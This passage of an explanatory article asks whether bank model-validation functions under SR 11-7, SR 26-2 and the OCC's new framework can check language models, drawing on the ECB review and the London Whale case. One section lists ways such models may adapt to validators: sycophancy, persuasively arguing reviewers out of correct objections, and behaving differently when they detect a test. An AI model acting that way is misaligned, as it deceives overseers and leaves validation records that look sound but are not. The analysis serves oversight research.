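# Can independent challenge functions validate AI systems that adapt to their validators?

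## What is an independent challenge function, and what does it assume?

An independent challenge function is a unit, inside or outside a bank, that examines the models the bank relies on. Its staff did not build those models, and they need enough standing in the organisation to get the models changed. US supervisors issued guidance on this kind of checking as early as 2000, and large banks now employ specialist teams to do it.

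The practice developed around statistical models that return the same number no matter who uses them. Banks have since begun to use large language models, which are trained on text and produce text in reply to a prompt. A language model's answers can depend on who is asking and what that person has already said. Whether independent checking still works on such a system depends a good deal on how the checking was meant to work.

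### Models and model risk

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7, gives the usual definition of a bank model, which is a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The guidance comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value securities and to work out how much capital to hold against losses.

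Suppose a bank has lent to 10,000 households. Its default-probability model uses each borrower's income, debts and payment record to estimate the chance that the borrower will stop paying within a year. The average estimate is 2%, so the bank expects about 200 defaults and sets its interest rates and reserves to match. By the end of the year, 300 borrowers have defaulted.

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The model in the example may contain an error, such as bad data, a poorly chosen formula or a coding mistake. It may also be sound but misused, as when a bank applies a model built on salaried borrowers to the self-employed. The bank cannot tell which of these has happened from the count of 300 defaults alone. The Federal Reserve and OCC held that skill cannot eliminate model risk, so banks should manage it like other risks, with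 limits on use, monitoring and cautious adjustments. They were also wary of these adjustments, because choosing an extreme point on a model's predicted distribution is not cautious if the distribution is wrong.

### Who does what

Banks commonly divide the work into three "lines of defence" (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026, *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*). Developers, the first line, build and test the model, and the business unit that uses it answers for the results. Validators, the second line, examine models they did not build. Internal audit, the third, checks the validators' work.

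In the example, analysts in the lending department write the default model. Validators then get the documentation, the data and, ideally, the code, and can recommend that the bank restrict or reject the model. Auditors check whether the validation happened on time, whether anyone acted on the findings, and whether the validators had an incentive to report bad news, but they do not redo the validation. Under SR 11-7, an auditor who has done some of the validation should not take part in the audit of the whole system.

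Checking a model shouldn't be left to the people who use it every day. They know the business and complain when a model produces odd results, but the Federal Reserve and OCC observed that users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage. If a model predicts that 2% of loans will default when the true rate is 3%, loan officers can lend more, at lower rates, and nobody in the lending department has much reason to object until the loans go bad.

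### Effective challenge

SR 11-7 calls good checking "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

A validator who reports to the head of lending, or whose bonus rises with loan volume, may see that 2% is too low and still have strong reasons not to write it down. This is why the agencies wanted validators separate from developers, with pay that reflects the quality of their reviews. They treated separation as a means to an end, and wanted banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes rather than by the organisation chart. Incentives can also push validators to look too hard for faults. In *Model Validation Need Not Be a Blood Sport*, published by the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), a practitioner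 who has worked as an outside validator describes the worry that nobody will take a review seriously if it finds no faults. That worry gives validators a reason to pad their reports with trivial findings.

An honest validator who lacks competence can still miss the problem. Such a validator can only confirm that the documents exist, and must take the developer's word for the difficult mathematics. SR 11-7 treats the developer as an important source of information about a model, but not as the only one.

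Without influence, a validator can reach the right conclusion without any effect on the model or its use. The same GARP author warns that a client who dislikes a negative report may ignore or even deride it. The agencies suggested checking for influence by looking for cases in which a validation led the bank to change a model or how it used the model.

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve staff members writing in a personal capacity, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that a challenge loses all its value if any one of these ingredients is missing. This is slightly too strong, because even a powerless validator leaves a written record that an auditor or supervisor may later find. But they are right that one ingredient cannot replace another. The agencies kept the idea when they replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk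 Management* (2026) refers to expertise, independence and organisational standing.

### The three parts of validation

Validation starts with conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of the model's design. Before the bank uses the default model, validators read the documentation and ask why the developers chose these variables and this data. They change the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs move by a sensible amount, then try extreme values to find where the model fails. They might learn that the developers estimated the model on data from five years of low unemployment. Even if every calculation is correct and the 2% figure is accurate for those years, it may not be much use for the next year.

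Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Here the model forecast 200 defaults and 300 occurred, so the validator has to decide whether the gap could be bad luck. If each of the 10,000 loans defaulted independently with a probability of 2%, the standard deviation of the total would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, and about 95% of years would bring between 173 and 227 defaults. A total of 300 is seven standard deviations above the forecast, so the model looks plainly wrong.

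However, loans do not default independently, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. In the standard model, which Nagaraj and Lee also use, each borrower defaults when a mix of a shared economic shock and a personal shock crosses a threshold. With a correlation of 0.15 between borrowers, a default rate of 3% or more occurs in roughly one year in five even if the long-run figure of 2% is exactly right. How strongly the 300 defaults count against that figure therefore depends on the correlation the validator assumes, and the validator has to defend that assumption.

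The validator can look at where the extra defaults fell. Ahmadi Achachlouei built an artificial test case in which a developer writes that a default model is acceptably accurate, although one segment of borrowers had 45 defaults against an expected 20. Suppose something similar happened at our bank. Of the 10,000 loans, 1,500 came through outside brokers, and 120 of those defaulted where the model predicted 30. The other 8,500 produced 180 defaults against a forecast of 170. A recession is unlikely to have affected the brokers' customers so much more than the others, so the model is probably missing something about them. The validator would also check whether the model still ranks borrowers in the right order of risk. If it does, the bank may only need to correct the level of its estimates.

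In SR 11-7, back-testing means comparing a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period not used in its development. Developers normally set aside part of their data and test the finished model on it, but the agencies did not accept this as a substitute for back-testing.

The remaining part, ongoing monitoring, continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate, that nobody has changed the code without approval and that today's customers resemble the ones the developers studied. They compare the model's estimates with outside benchmarks such as credit-bureau data. They also track overrides, cases where a loan officer sets aside the model's answer, because a model needs rebuilding if overrides regularly improve on its results. In the example, monitoring could have picked up the growing share of broker loans in the spring and the first missed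 payments soon after, months before anyone counted 300 defaults. If the developers then adjust the model, the bank should compare the old and new versions against real outcomes, and reconsider the adjustment if the new version does no better.

### The fixed-output assumption

SR 11-7 discusses at length how to keep the validator independent of the developer, but independent challenge also assumes that the model behaves the same way whoever runs it, which the agencies had no need to spell out in 2011. The default model returns the same probability for the same borrower whether a developer, a validator or a loan officer types in the figures. Its output can be written as f(x), where x is the borrower's data, and nothing in f depends on who is running the model or why. A validator can therefore test it on past cases, measure the error and conclude that loan officers will meet the same error on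 similar cases. The economy may change, and monitoring exists to catch that, but the model stays the same until someone with authority changes it.

A language model does not fit this description because its output depends on the whole prompt, including the bank's instructions, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and whatever users have said about themselves. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat each answer as a single draw from a distribution. They replace f(x) with p(y | x, c), the probability of answer y given the case x and everything else in the prompt, c. One of their examples is a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments, with a rule that rates anyone whose payments take 30% to 50% of income as medium risk. The ratio is 40%, so the right answer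 is "medium", and ordinary software applying the rule would give it every time. With a language model, the validator has to find out how often the answer is "medium", and under which wordings. The test result applies to real use only if the distribution stays much the same when the loan officer's c replaces the test's.

Answers to an identical prompt also vary between runs, because the model picks each word partly at random. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), which studied financial tasks, reports that turning the randomness off does not always stop this variation.

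Many tasks have no single correct answer. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) describes a pilot in which a global bank used Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4 to draft credit memos, which set out the case for a loan. A bank can eventually check a predicted probability of default against actual defaults, but no later event shows whether a paragraph in a memo was well judged, so outcomes analysis depends on the judgement of a person or another model. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, list separate qualities that a grader of summaries would need to score, including completeness, factual accuracy and fluency.

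The model often belongs to a vendor, so the bank sends prompts through an interface and cannot inspect the training data or the code. SR 11-7 anticipated that vendors might withhold such details and advised relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Both methods study the model's outputs, which is a problem if those outputs depend on who is testing it. The vendor may also update the model, which Nagaraj and Lee would treat as grounds for a new validation. Even if the model stays the same, the bank can change the software around it. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) argues that validation in one software set-up does not carry over to a deployment that supplies the bank's rules differently. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) similarly concludes that validation should cover the entire application.

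Validators can handle much of this variation with more testing. If answers vary at random, they can run each case a hundred times, and if wording matters, they can try many wordings. Repetition stops helping when the answers vary because the system is being checked.

### Four forms of adaptation

Adaptation to the validator means any change in a system's output caused by who is checking it, what they have said, or the fact of being checked. Four forms matter for banks:

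1. The model agrees with the view a reviewer has stated or implied, at the cost of accuracy, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy and have measured in experiments.
2. The model argues back, and does it persuasively enough that the reviewer drops a correct objection.
3. The model acts differently under test, which requires evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use.
4. The developer tunes the model to the test, so that it scores well on the questions validators are known to ask without being equally good at the work.

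Bank validators have met the last of these before. A developer can fit a default model so closely to the available data that it looks excellent until new loans arrive, and the standard defence is back-testing on fresh outcomes. Nagaraj and Lee write that acting differently under test has "no banking analogue". Agreeing and arguing back do have a human analogue, since developers have always been able to flatter or out-talk a validator. SR 11-7's remedy was to test the model instead of relying on the developer's account. When the model itself agrees or argues, testing it exposes the validator to the same kind of influence.

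## Must banks still apply independent challenge to language models?

No US rule or guidance now calls for banks to apply effective challenge to language models. Banks still have a legal duty to operate safely, and examiners have begun to ask how banks control AI, so a bank that did no independent checking would be taking a risk. But each bank mostly decides how much checking to do and how independent the checkers should be. Supervisors in some other countries give banks less discretion.

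### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance. The FDIC insures bank deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. Bankers call the new guidance SR 26-2, after its Federal Reserve number.

Part of the reason was that people had come to treat SR 11-7 as a rulebook. A law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), describes heavy spending by banks on regular validation cycles and documentation. Industry feedback and comments from the OCC suggested that this went further than the agencies had intended, especially at small community banks. Another law firm compared the old and new texts in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and found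 these main differences:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or OCC; $1 billion in assets at the FDIC from 2017 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model | No set interval |
| Validators' independence | Long discussion, with suggestions on pay | One short requirement of "sufficient independence" |
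| Board of directors | Approves model risk policies every year | No specific duties |
| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation, contingency plans | Validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis; no mention of contingency plans |
| Departing from the guidance | Unclear, because the text referred to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism |

The size threshold is not strict, and a smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it runs many complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking. Within a bank, the amount of checking depends on a model's materiality, which combines its exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on the output) with its purpose. The default model from the previous section would rank high because the bank relies on it to set interest rates and reserves. The bank may do no more than list an immaterial model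 and watch for signs that it has become material.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model before it is validated. In that case, they suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until the validators have finished.

The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law, or whose poor management of model risk leads to "unsafe or unsound practices". But an examiner who finds that nobody validated the default model can no longer criticize the bank just for departing from the guidance. The examiner would have to show that lending on an unchecked 2% estimate was unsafe, which is hard to do before the loans go bad. Validators inside the bank also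 can no longer warn a reluctant business unit that skipping a review will itself draw criticism.

SR 26-2 is one of several recent policies that restrain examiners. In October 2026, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator argued that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI.

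### The exclusion of generative AI

Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes language models from the guidance. The exclusion covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks such as making a payment with little human direction. The agencies exclude both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank's own risk management and governance to determine what controls these systems need. The guidance still applies to other kinds of AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that scores card payments for fraud.

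The agencies defined the scope of SR 26-2 by technology, so it can cover one model and exclude another that does the same job. Suppose the bank replaces its model for predicting defaults with a language model that reads each application and returns a probability of default. The bank would use the new model for the same lending decisions and could compare its forecasts with actual defaults a year later, but SR 26-2 would no longer apply.

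Sullivan & Cromwell point out that SR 11-7 covered a method only if its output was quantitative, so a bank could already have argued that a language model that drafts credit memos did not count as a model. The exclusion therefore makes the most difference to language models that produce numbers, which are also the best suited to outcomes analysis.

The agencies presented the exclusion as a first step. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said they planned to issue a request for information, a formal invitation to banks and the public to comment, "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. Almost three months later, on 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not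 appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

### Effective challenge in the new guidance

The agencies kept effective challenge for the models that remain in scope, but reworded it. The expertise they now ask for is much the same as the competence in SR 11-7, and influence appears in both documents. They made one substantive change, replacing incentives with independence.

A formally independent validator can still have a reason to keep quiet about a model's flaws. For example, a validator outside the lending department may receive a bonus that depends on the whole bank's profits. SR 11-7's advice on validators' pay addressed this problem, but the agencies dropped that advice in 2026. Their guidance now mentions incentives only in its discussion of governance, where it lists a mismatch between the incentives of development and validation groups as an example of a conflict of interest.

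The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review", not on how a bank organises its risk management. This is close to their view in SR 11-7. It is reasonable, because a bank may get a better review from a knowledgeable colleague of the developer than from an outsider who cannot follow the code.

The drawback is that rigour is harder to inspect. An examiner can see from an organisation chart in a few minutes whether validators report to the head of lending, but has to study the review itself to judge its quality. With a language model, even a careful reading may not be enough. If the model tended to agree with whatever the validator seemed to expect, the file would contain a long series of satisfactory test results and look rigorous.

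Lawyers and consultants disagree about how demanding SR 26-2 is for banks that buy models from vendors. The agencies call it sound practice for a bank to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to document any changes it makes to suit its business. Sullivan & Cromwell calls this a lighter touch than before. CRA sees a higher bar for understanding the vendor's model and its documentation, and reports that practitioners are concerned about the new wording, particularly for banks that rely heavily on outside models.

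Both readings have some support in the text. The agencies make fewer specific demands, but a bank still has to know how the model works. That would be difficult with a commercial language model, because the bank cannot inspect the training data.

A bank that buys a language model has to consider separate guidance on suppliers and other third parties, which the agencies are also rewriting. The proposed text is principles-based and non-binding, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Comments are due by 16 December 2026.

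### What examiners have been asking

Examiners have raised AI with banks without waiting for new guidance. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that staff of the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about it during routine examinations. They asked whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut the system down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards for security and governance. At that stage, they were only trying to learn how banks were using the technology.

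*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October US regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

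The federal questions that reporters have described are mostly about keeping a system within its limits and stopping it when something goes wrong. These are sensible questions, but a bank could answer all of them well without knowing how often its language model is wrong. None of the reported questions deals with whether a validator's test results would hold for the loan officers who use the system.

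### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC went further on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which introduced a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's new name for all AI, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already deals with other models. The framework is the closest thing US banks have to federal guidance on independent challenge for the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

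Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports, though, that the framework contains no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Under the framework, examiners should tailor their work to the importance of each AI use and the size of the bank, and should not treat AI as a separate category of risk.

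Under the framework, a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a system increases. For uses with serious consequences, the OCC mentions tighter limits on what the system may do alone, more direct human oversight and "more independent validation". For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This is a better criterion than the one in footnote 3 of SR 26-2 because it depends on what the system does. A language model that estimates default probabilities would receive more scrutiny than one that tidies up meeting notes.

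The framework has sixteen components, and three of them bear directly on independent challenge.

According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC considers that some of the established principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for AI, including those on validation and monitoring. But a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work. Possible reasons include the consequences of the use, how fast the system changes, its tendency to give different answers to the same prompt, and its reliance on a vendor's continuously updated models.

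These reasons could justify either more checking or less. If a vendor updates a model every few weeks, one bank may decide to test it that often, while another may decide that a full validation is pointless because it would soon be out of date. Banks could also use these reasons to require more or less independence from their testers. Frequent changes are an obvious reason to test more often, but it is harder to see why they would justify using testers who are less independent.

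Testing is a separate component, and Morrison Foerster report that its appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence may also depend on how important the use is. A related component, monitoring, covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This distinction matters for language models because a system that answers correctly 99 times in 100 may still make its one mistake on a very large loan.

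The remaining component combines internal audit with independent challenge. The OCC counts it as a source of assurance, or evidence that a bank's controls continue to work, and counts model risk management as one of the controls. This grouping is not a reason for banks to hand the challenge to their auditors, since SR 26-2 keeps audit and validation separate. There is already some unease about how much US supervision relies on auditors. In *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, Xiao (2026) reported that risk managers had warned that auditors were taking the place of supervisors and that this could compromise independence.

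Banks preparing for an examination will probably study the framework closely despite its status, since Morrison Foerster advise that it offers insight into what OCC examiners may consider. But a bank that disagrees with an examiner can point out that almost everything in the document is optional. Of the three agencies, only the OCC is behind it, so it does not bind examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

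### How other countries treat language models

CRA describe national approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent, and the treatment of generative AI is a clear example.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects model validation to provide continuing, independent and effective challenge. This expectation comes from one of the five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it can cover a language model that writes a credit memo. The PRA has not written a separate rulebook for generative AI, but it discussed AI and model risk with firms at roundtables in October 2025 and February 2026.

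Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) went further in Guideline E-23, which it completed in September 2025. OSFI's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks, and OSFI asks for review in proportion to each model's risk. The guideline does not take effect until May 2027.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reported in a December 2024 paper that banks generally required independent validation for higher-risk AI and accepted review by colleagues for the rest. In November 2025 MAS proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents, and took comments until the end of January 2026.

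The European Union relies partly on its AI Act, which is binding and treats AI used to assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. The Act requires documentation, human oversight and accuracy testing, but lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance. A bank that builds such a system could therefore meet these requirements without the kind of independent challenge SR 11-7 described, although EU capital rules separately require independent validation of the models banks use to calculate capital. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

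European supervisors also have a more immediate worry, that rapid advances in AI could seriously disrupt financial markets. Anand and colleagues reported in October that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans in case this happened.

### Did the exclusion leave a gap?

Supporters of the exclusion argue that SR 11-7 never suited language models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, which is otherwise critical of the agencies, accepts this point and argues that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty that slowed careful projects. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the new guidance because it left room for responsible innovation.

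The same contributor objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, a model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds, and the bank had to monitor it. These arrangements matter more when several AI agents work in sequence, because each agent uses the previous one's output and an early mistake can pass through the whole process. The article cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those figures are for companies in general, and banks may be better prepared.

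Some state attorneys general share the concern and want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

One reply is that the gap is smaller than it looks, because banks' general duties still apply. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance but says banks still have to face its risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise thinks examiners have tools they can use now. Harker expects them to keep asking banks what their effective challenge is, whatever SR 26-2 covers.

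In support of this, the contributor notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies had issued it as guidance. This support is weaker than it seems because the conclusion was about the Congressional Review Act, which determines whether an agency must submit a document to Congress, and it did not make SR 11-7 binding on banks.

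A bank's general duty to operate safely also does not specify how many people should test a language model, or whether they may report to the person who wants to launch it. A cautious bank will probably keep its validators involved anyway. At a less cautious bank, an executive in a hurry can now tell the validators that no guidance requires their review, and they will find it harder to insist. The exclusion is therefore likely to have the most effect at banks where independent challenge was already weak.

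Another defence is that the exclusion was meant to be temporary. A post on the *Community Blog* (2026) of FINOS, an open-source software group for the financial industry, described it as an opening for comment and not a retreat. That was a fair reading in May, but it has become less convincing with each month that the request for information has not appeared. The speed of change does not fully explain the delay either, because the OCC faced the same difficulty with its examiner framework and responded by publishing a document that it intends to update regularly.

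The two sides are largely discussing different parts of SR 11-7. Critics are right that many of its tests are designed for models with fixed outputs, and a bank that relied on those tests alone could become falsely confident in a language model. But the requirements for the people who check models do not depend on fixed outputs. The agencies could have left the choice of tests open and still asked banks to have people who meet those requirements check their language models.

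## How has independent challenge failed in banks, and what part do incentives play?

Independent challenge has often failed even on ordinary models, which behave the same way whoever checks them. In the best-documented cases, people who stood to gain from a low estimate of risk produced one, and the staff who should have objected lacked the time, skill or standing to stop them. Incentives explain much of this. The strongest evidence comes from outside banking. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

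### What the ECB found at 65 banks

The broadest evidence on bank validators comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Many of these banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. A lower estimate of risk lets a bank hold less capital against the same loans, which usually raises the return to shareholders. Banks therefore always have a reason to prefer low estimates. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors worried that differences between banks' estimates did not always reflect differences in risk.

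The ECB began reviewing banks' internal models in 2016. According to *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (ECB, 2021), its inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,800 findings, or faults that needed a supervisor's attention. They rated about 30% of the findings as severe.

Supervisors had already approved these models, and the banks' own validators were supposed to review them regularly. The validators must have missed some of the faults, and they may have reported others that nobody corrected. The ECB's totals do not separate the two, although a missed fault suggests that validators lacked competence or had a reason to overlook it, while a reported fault left uncorrected suggests that they lacked influence.

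The inspectors also examined the validators' work and found the most widespread problems in models of counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a derivatives contract will fail to pay. Every investigation of these models produced at least one finding on validation or governance, and in 60% of cases the findings were severe.

A separate part of the review covered how banks organised their modelling in general. The ECB sent banks letters listing 639 departures from its expectations, and made 45 formal findings in binding decisions. Most of the formal findings concerned either internal validation or how banks decided which loans their models should cover. Validators often had not run all the appropriate tests, or had no adequate threshold for deciding when a result was bad. Without one, a validator can record that a model predicted 200 defaults and 300 occurred without having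 to conclude that the model failed.

The ECB's *Status update on TRIM* (2018), a letter to banks about its targeted review of internal models, gave some early figures on independence. Of 21 banks that received a binding decision, four (19%) did not strictly separate validators from the staff who developed or monitored models. Three (14%) had validation units with too few resources to do their job properly, and five (24%) could not show annual back-testing for some of their models. The four banks without strict separation were about 7% of the 55 that received follow-up letters in this part of the review.

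Severe faults in the models themselves were much more common. For loans to households and small businesses, 67% of investigations found at least one severe fault in the estimates of default probability. The share was 95% for estimates of loss given default, the part of a loan that the bank loses when the borrower stops paying. Most of the banks with faulty models therefore seem to have had separate validators. This fits the US agencies' remark in SR 26-2 that good validation depends more on the review itself than on the organisation chart. The findings do not show that separation is useless, because the ECB had no comparable group of banks without it.

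The review also raised banks' capital requirements, which are calculated as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The ECB estimated that its restrictions, together with the model changes it approved, would add about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets that the inspected models covered. This increase is consistent with banks having underestimated risk, but it is weak evidence that they did so on purpose. The ECB imposed restrictions where a fault had led to too little capital, so the total could have risen even if the banks' errors went in both directions. It also attributed some of the findings to unclear rules and to differences in how national supervisors had interpreted them.

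The review also cannot show how much difference better validation would have made. The ECB thought banks' modelling choices contributed more than their internal organisation to unjustified differences in capital, though it said it could not demonstrate this. It still wanted stronger validation units, with proper follow-up of the problems they raised.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, made the trades. One of the office's traders in London took such large positions that people in the market called him the London Whale.

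The bank limited the office's risk partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. With a 95% VaR of $100 million, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. The traders had to reduce their positions or get permission if VaR exceeded their limit. A model that produced a lower VaR would let them trade more.

A management task force at the bank and a US Senate subcommittee investigated what happened next. According to the task force, a senior trader responsible for the portfolio thought that the existing VaR model overstated the risk, and a quantitative analyst in the same office was assigned to build another. The analyst had never built a VaR model and had little support.

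In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit for four days in a row (Metrick, 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*). The breach also pushed the whole bank over its own VaR limit of $125 million, according to the Senate subcommittee's report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Senior executives raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, after staff told them that a better model was coming and would lower the VaR.

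By then the Model Review Group, the bank's validators, was reviewing the new model. The validators saw that staff ran it by copying numbers by hand from one spreadsheet to the next, and recognised that this was prone to error. They approved it anyway, on the understanding that the Chief Investment Office would automate the process, which it never did. They also asked for only limited back-testing and did not study the results closely enough. The task force found emails in which the office pressed for a quick decision, and some evidence that the validators had hurried as a result.

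The office switched to the new model on 30 January, and its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank acknowledged in its report that a mistake in a spreadsheet formula had contributed to the fall.

The analyst had meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the correct result is 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the spreadsheet halved every change and made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

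A longer back-test would probably have exposed a problem of this size, even if the validators had not found the faulty formula. Over a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on 12 or 13 days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, losses would exceed half that VaR on about 51 days. Even 40 days of data would have shown roughly eight breaches instead of the expected two.

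The traders kept buying, and the face value of the contracts in their portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. In May the bank disclosed the first losses and returned to the old model. It also corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*.

The office accepted a low risk estimate from a hastily reviewed spreadsheet but looked for reasons to reject a high one. According to the Senate report, a separate model, which the bank used for capital rules, estimated early in 2012 that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A risk manager in the office called the numbers "garbage". The estimate turned out to be almost exactly right, although that may have been partly luck.

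The VaR model was only one of several causes of the loss. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the portfolio's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and the traders carried on. They might have ignored an accurate VaR too. The old model also gave no direct warning of a loss in the billions, because it measured losses over a single day and this loss built up over months. Still, the faulty model removed one clear signal while the portfolio was growing fastest.

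All three ingredients of effective challenge were weak. The traders had an incentive to seek a lower number, and the analyst who built the model worked in their office. The validators were formally independent, but they failed to run or interpret a basic test. They also had too little influence to make the office keep its promise to automate the spreadsheets. Some of the office's risk managers told the task force that they had not felt independent enough to challenge the traders. Their new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the position.

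The bank's own account deserves some caution. Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review inside job* (2013) quotes Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who doubted that a review directed by the bank's employees could be unbiased, even with outside lawyers, and thought this one was trying to limit the damage. However, the Senate investigators, who had their own access to documents and witnesses, agreed with the bank on the main facts about the model, though they were harsher on its managers.

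The board's remedies addressed much the same issues as SR 11-7. In its *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing to investors, JPMorgan Chase said its directors would make clear what they expected of risk staff in "capabilities, stature, and independence". A board committee would receive more systematic reports on model approvals and would have to approve hiring or firing the chief risk officer. The board also halved the chief executive's pay for 2012, and the bank took back as much pay as it could from those most directly involved. These penalties may deter other traders, but they came after the loss and did not reward validators for objecting in time.

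### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

Unlike JPMorgan, which had changed a whole model, Silicon Valley Bank changed only an assumption. It took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bank failed in March 2023, after it sold bonds at a loss and depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

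The bank measured this risk with a model of the economic value of its equity, the present value of what it owns minus the present value of what it owes. Higher rates reduce the value of the bonds but make existing deposits more valuable to the bank, because it can keep paying depositors a low rate while new borrowing becomes expensive. The size of this benefit depends on how long depositors stay, which nobody knows in advance.

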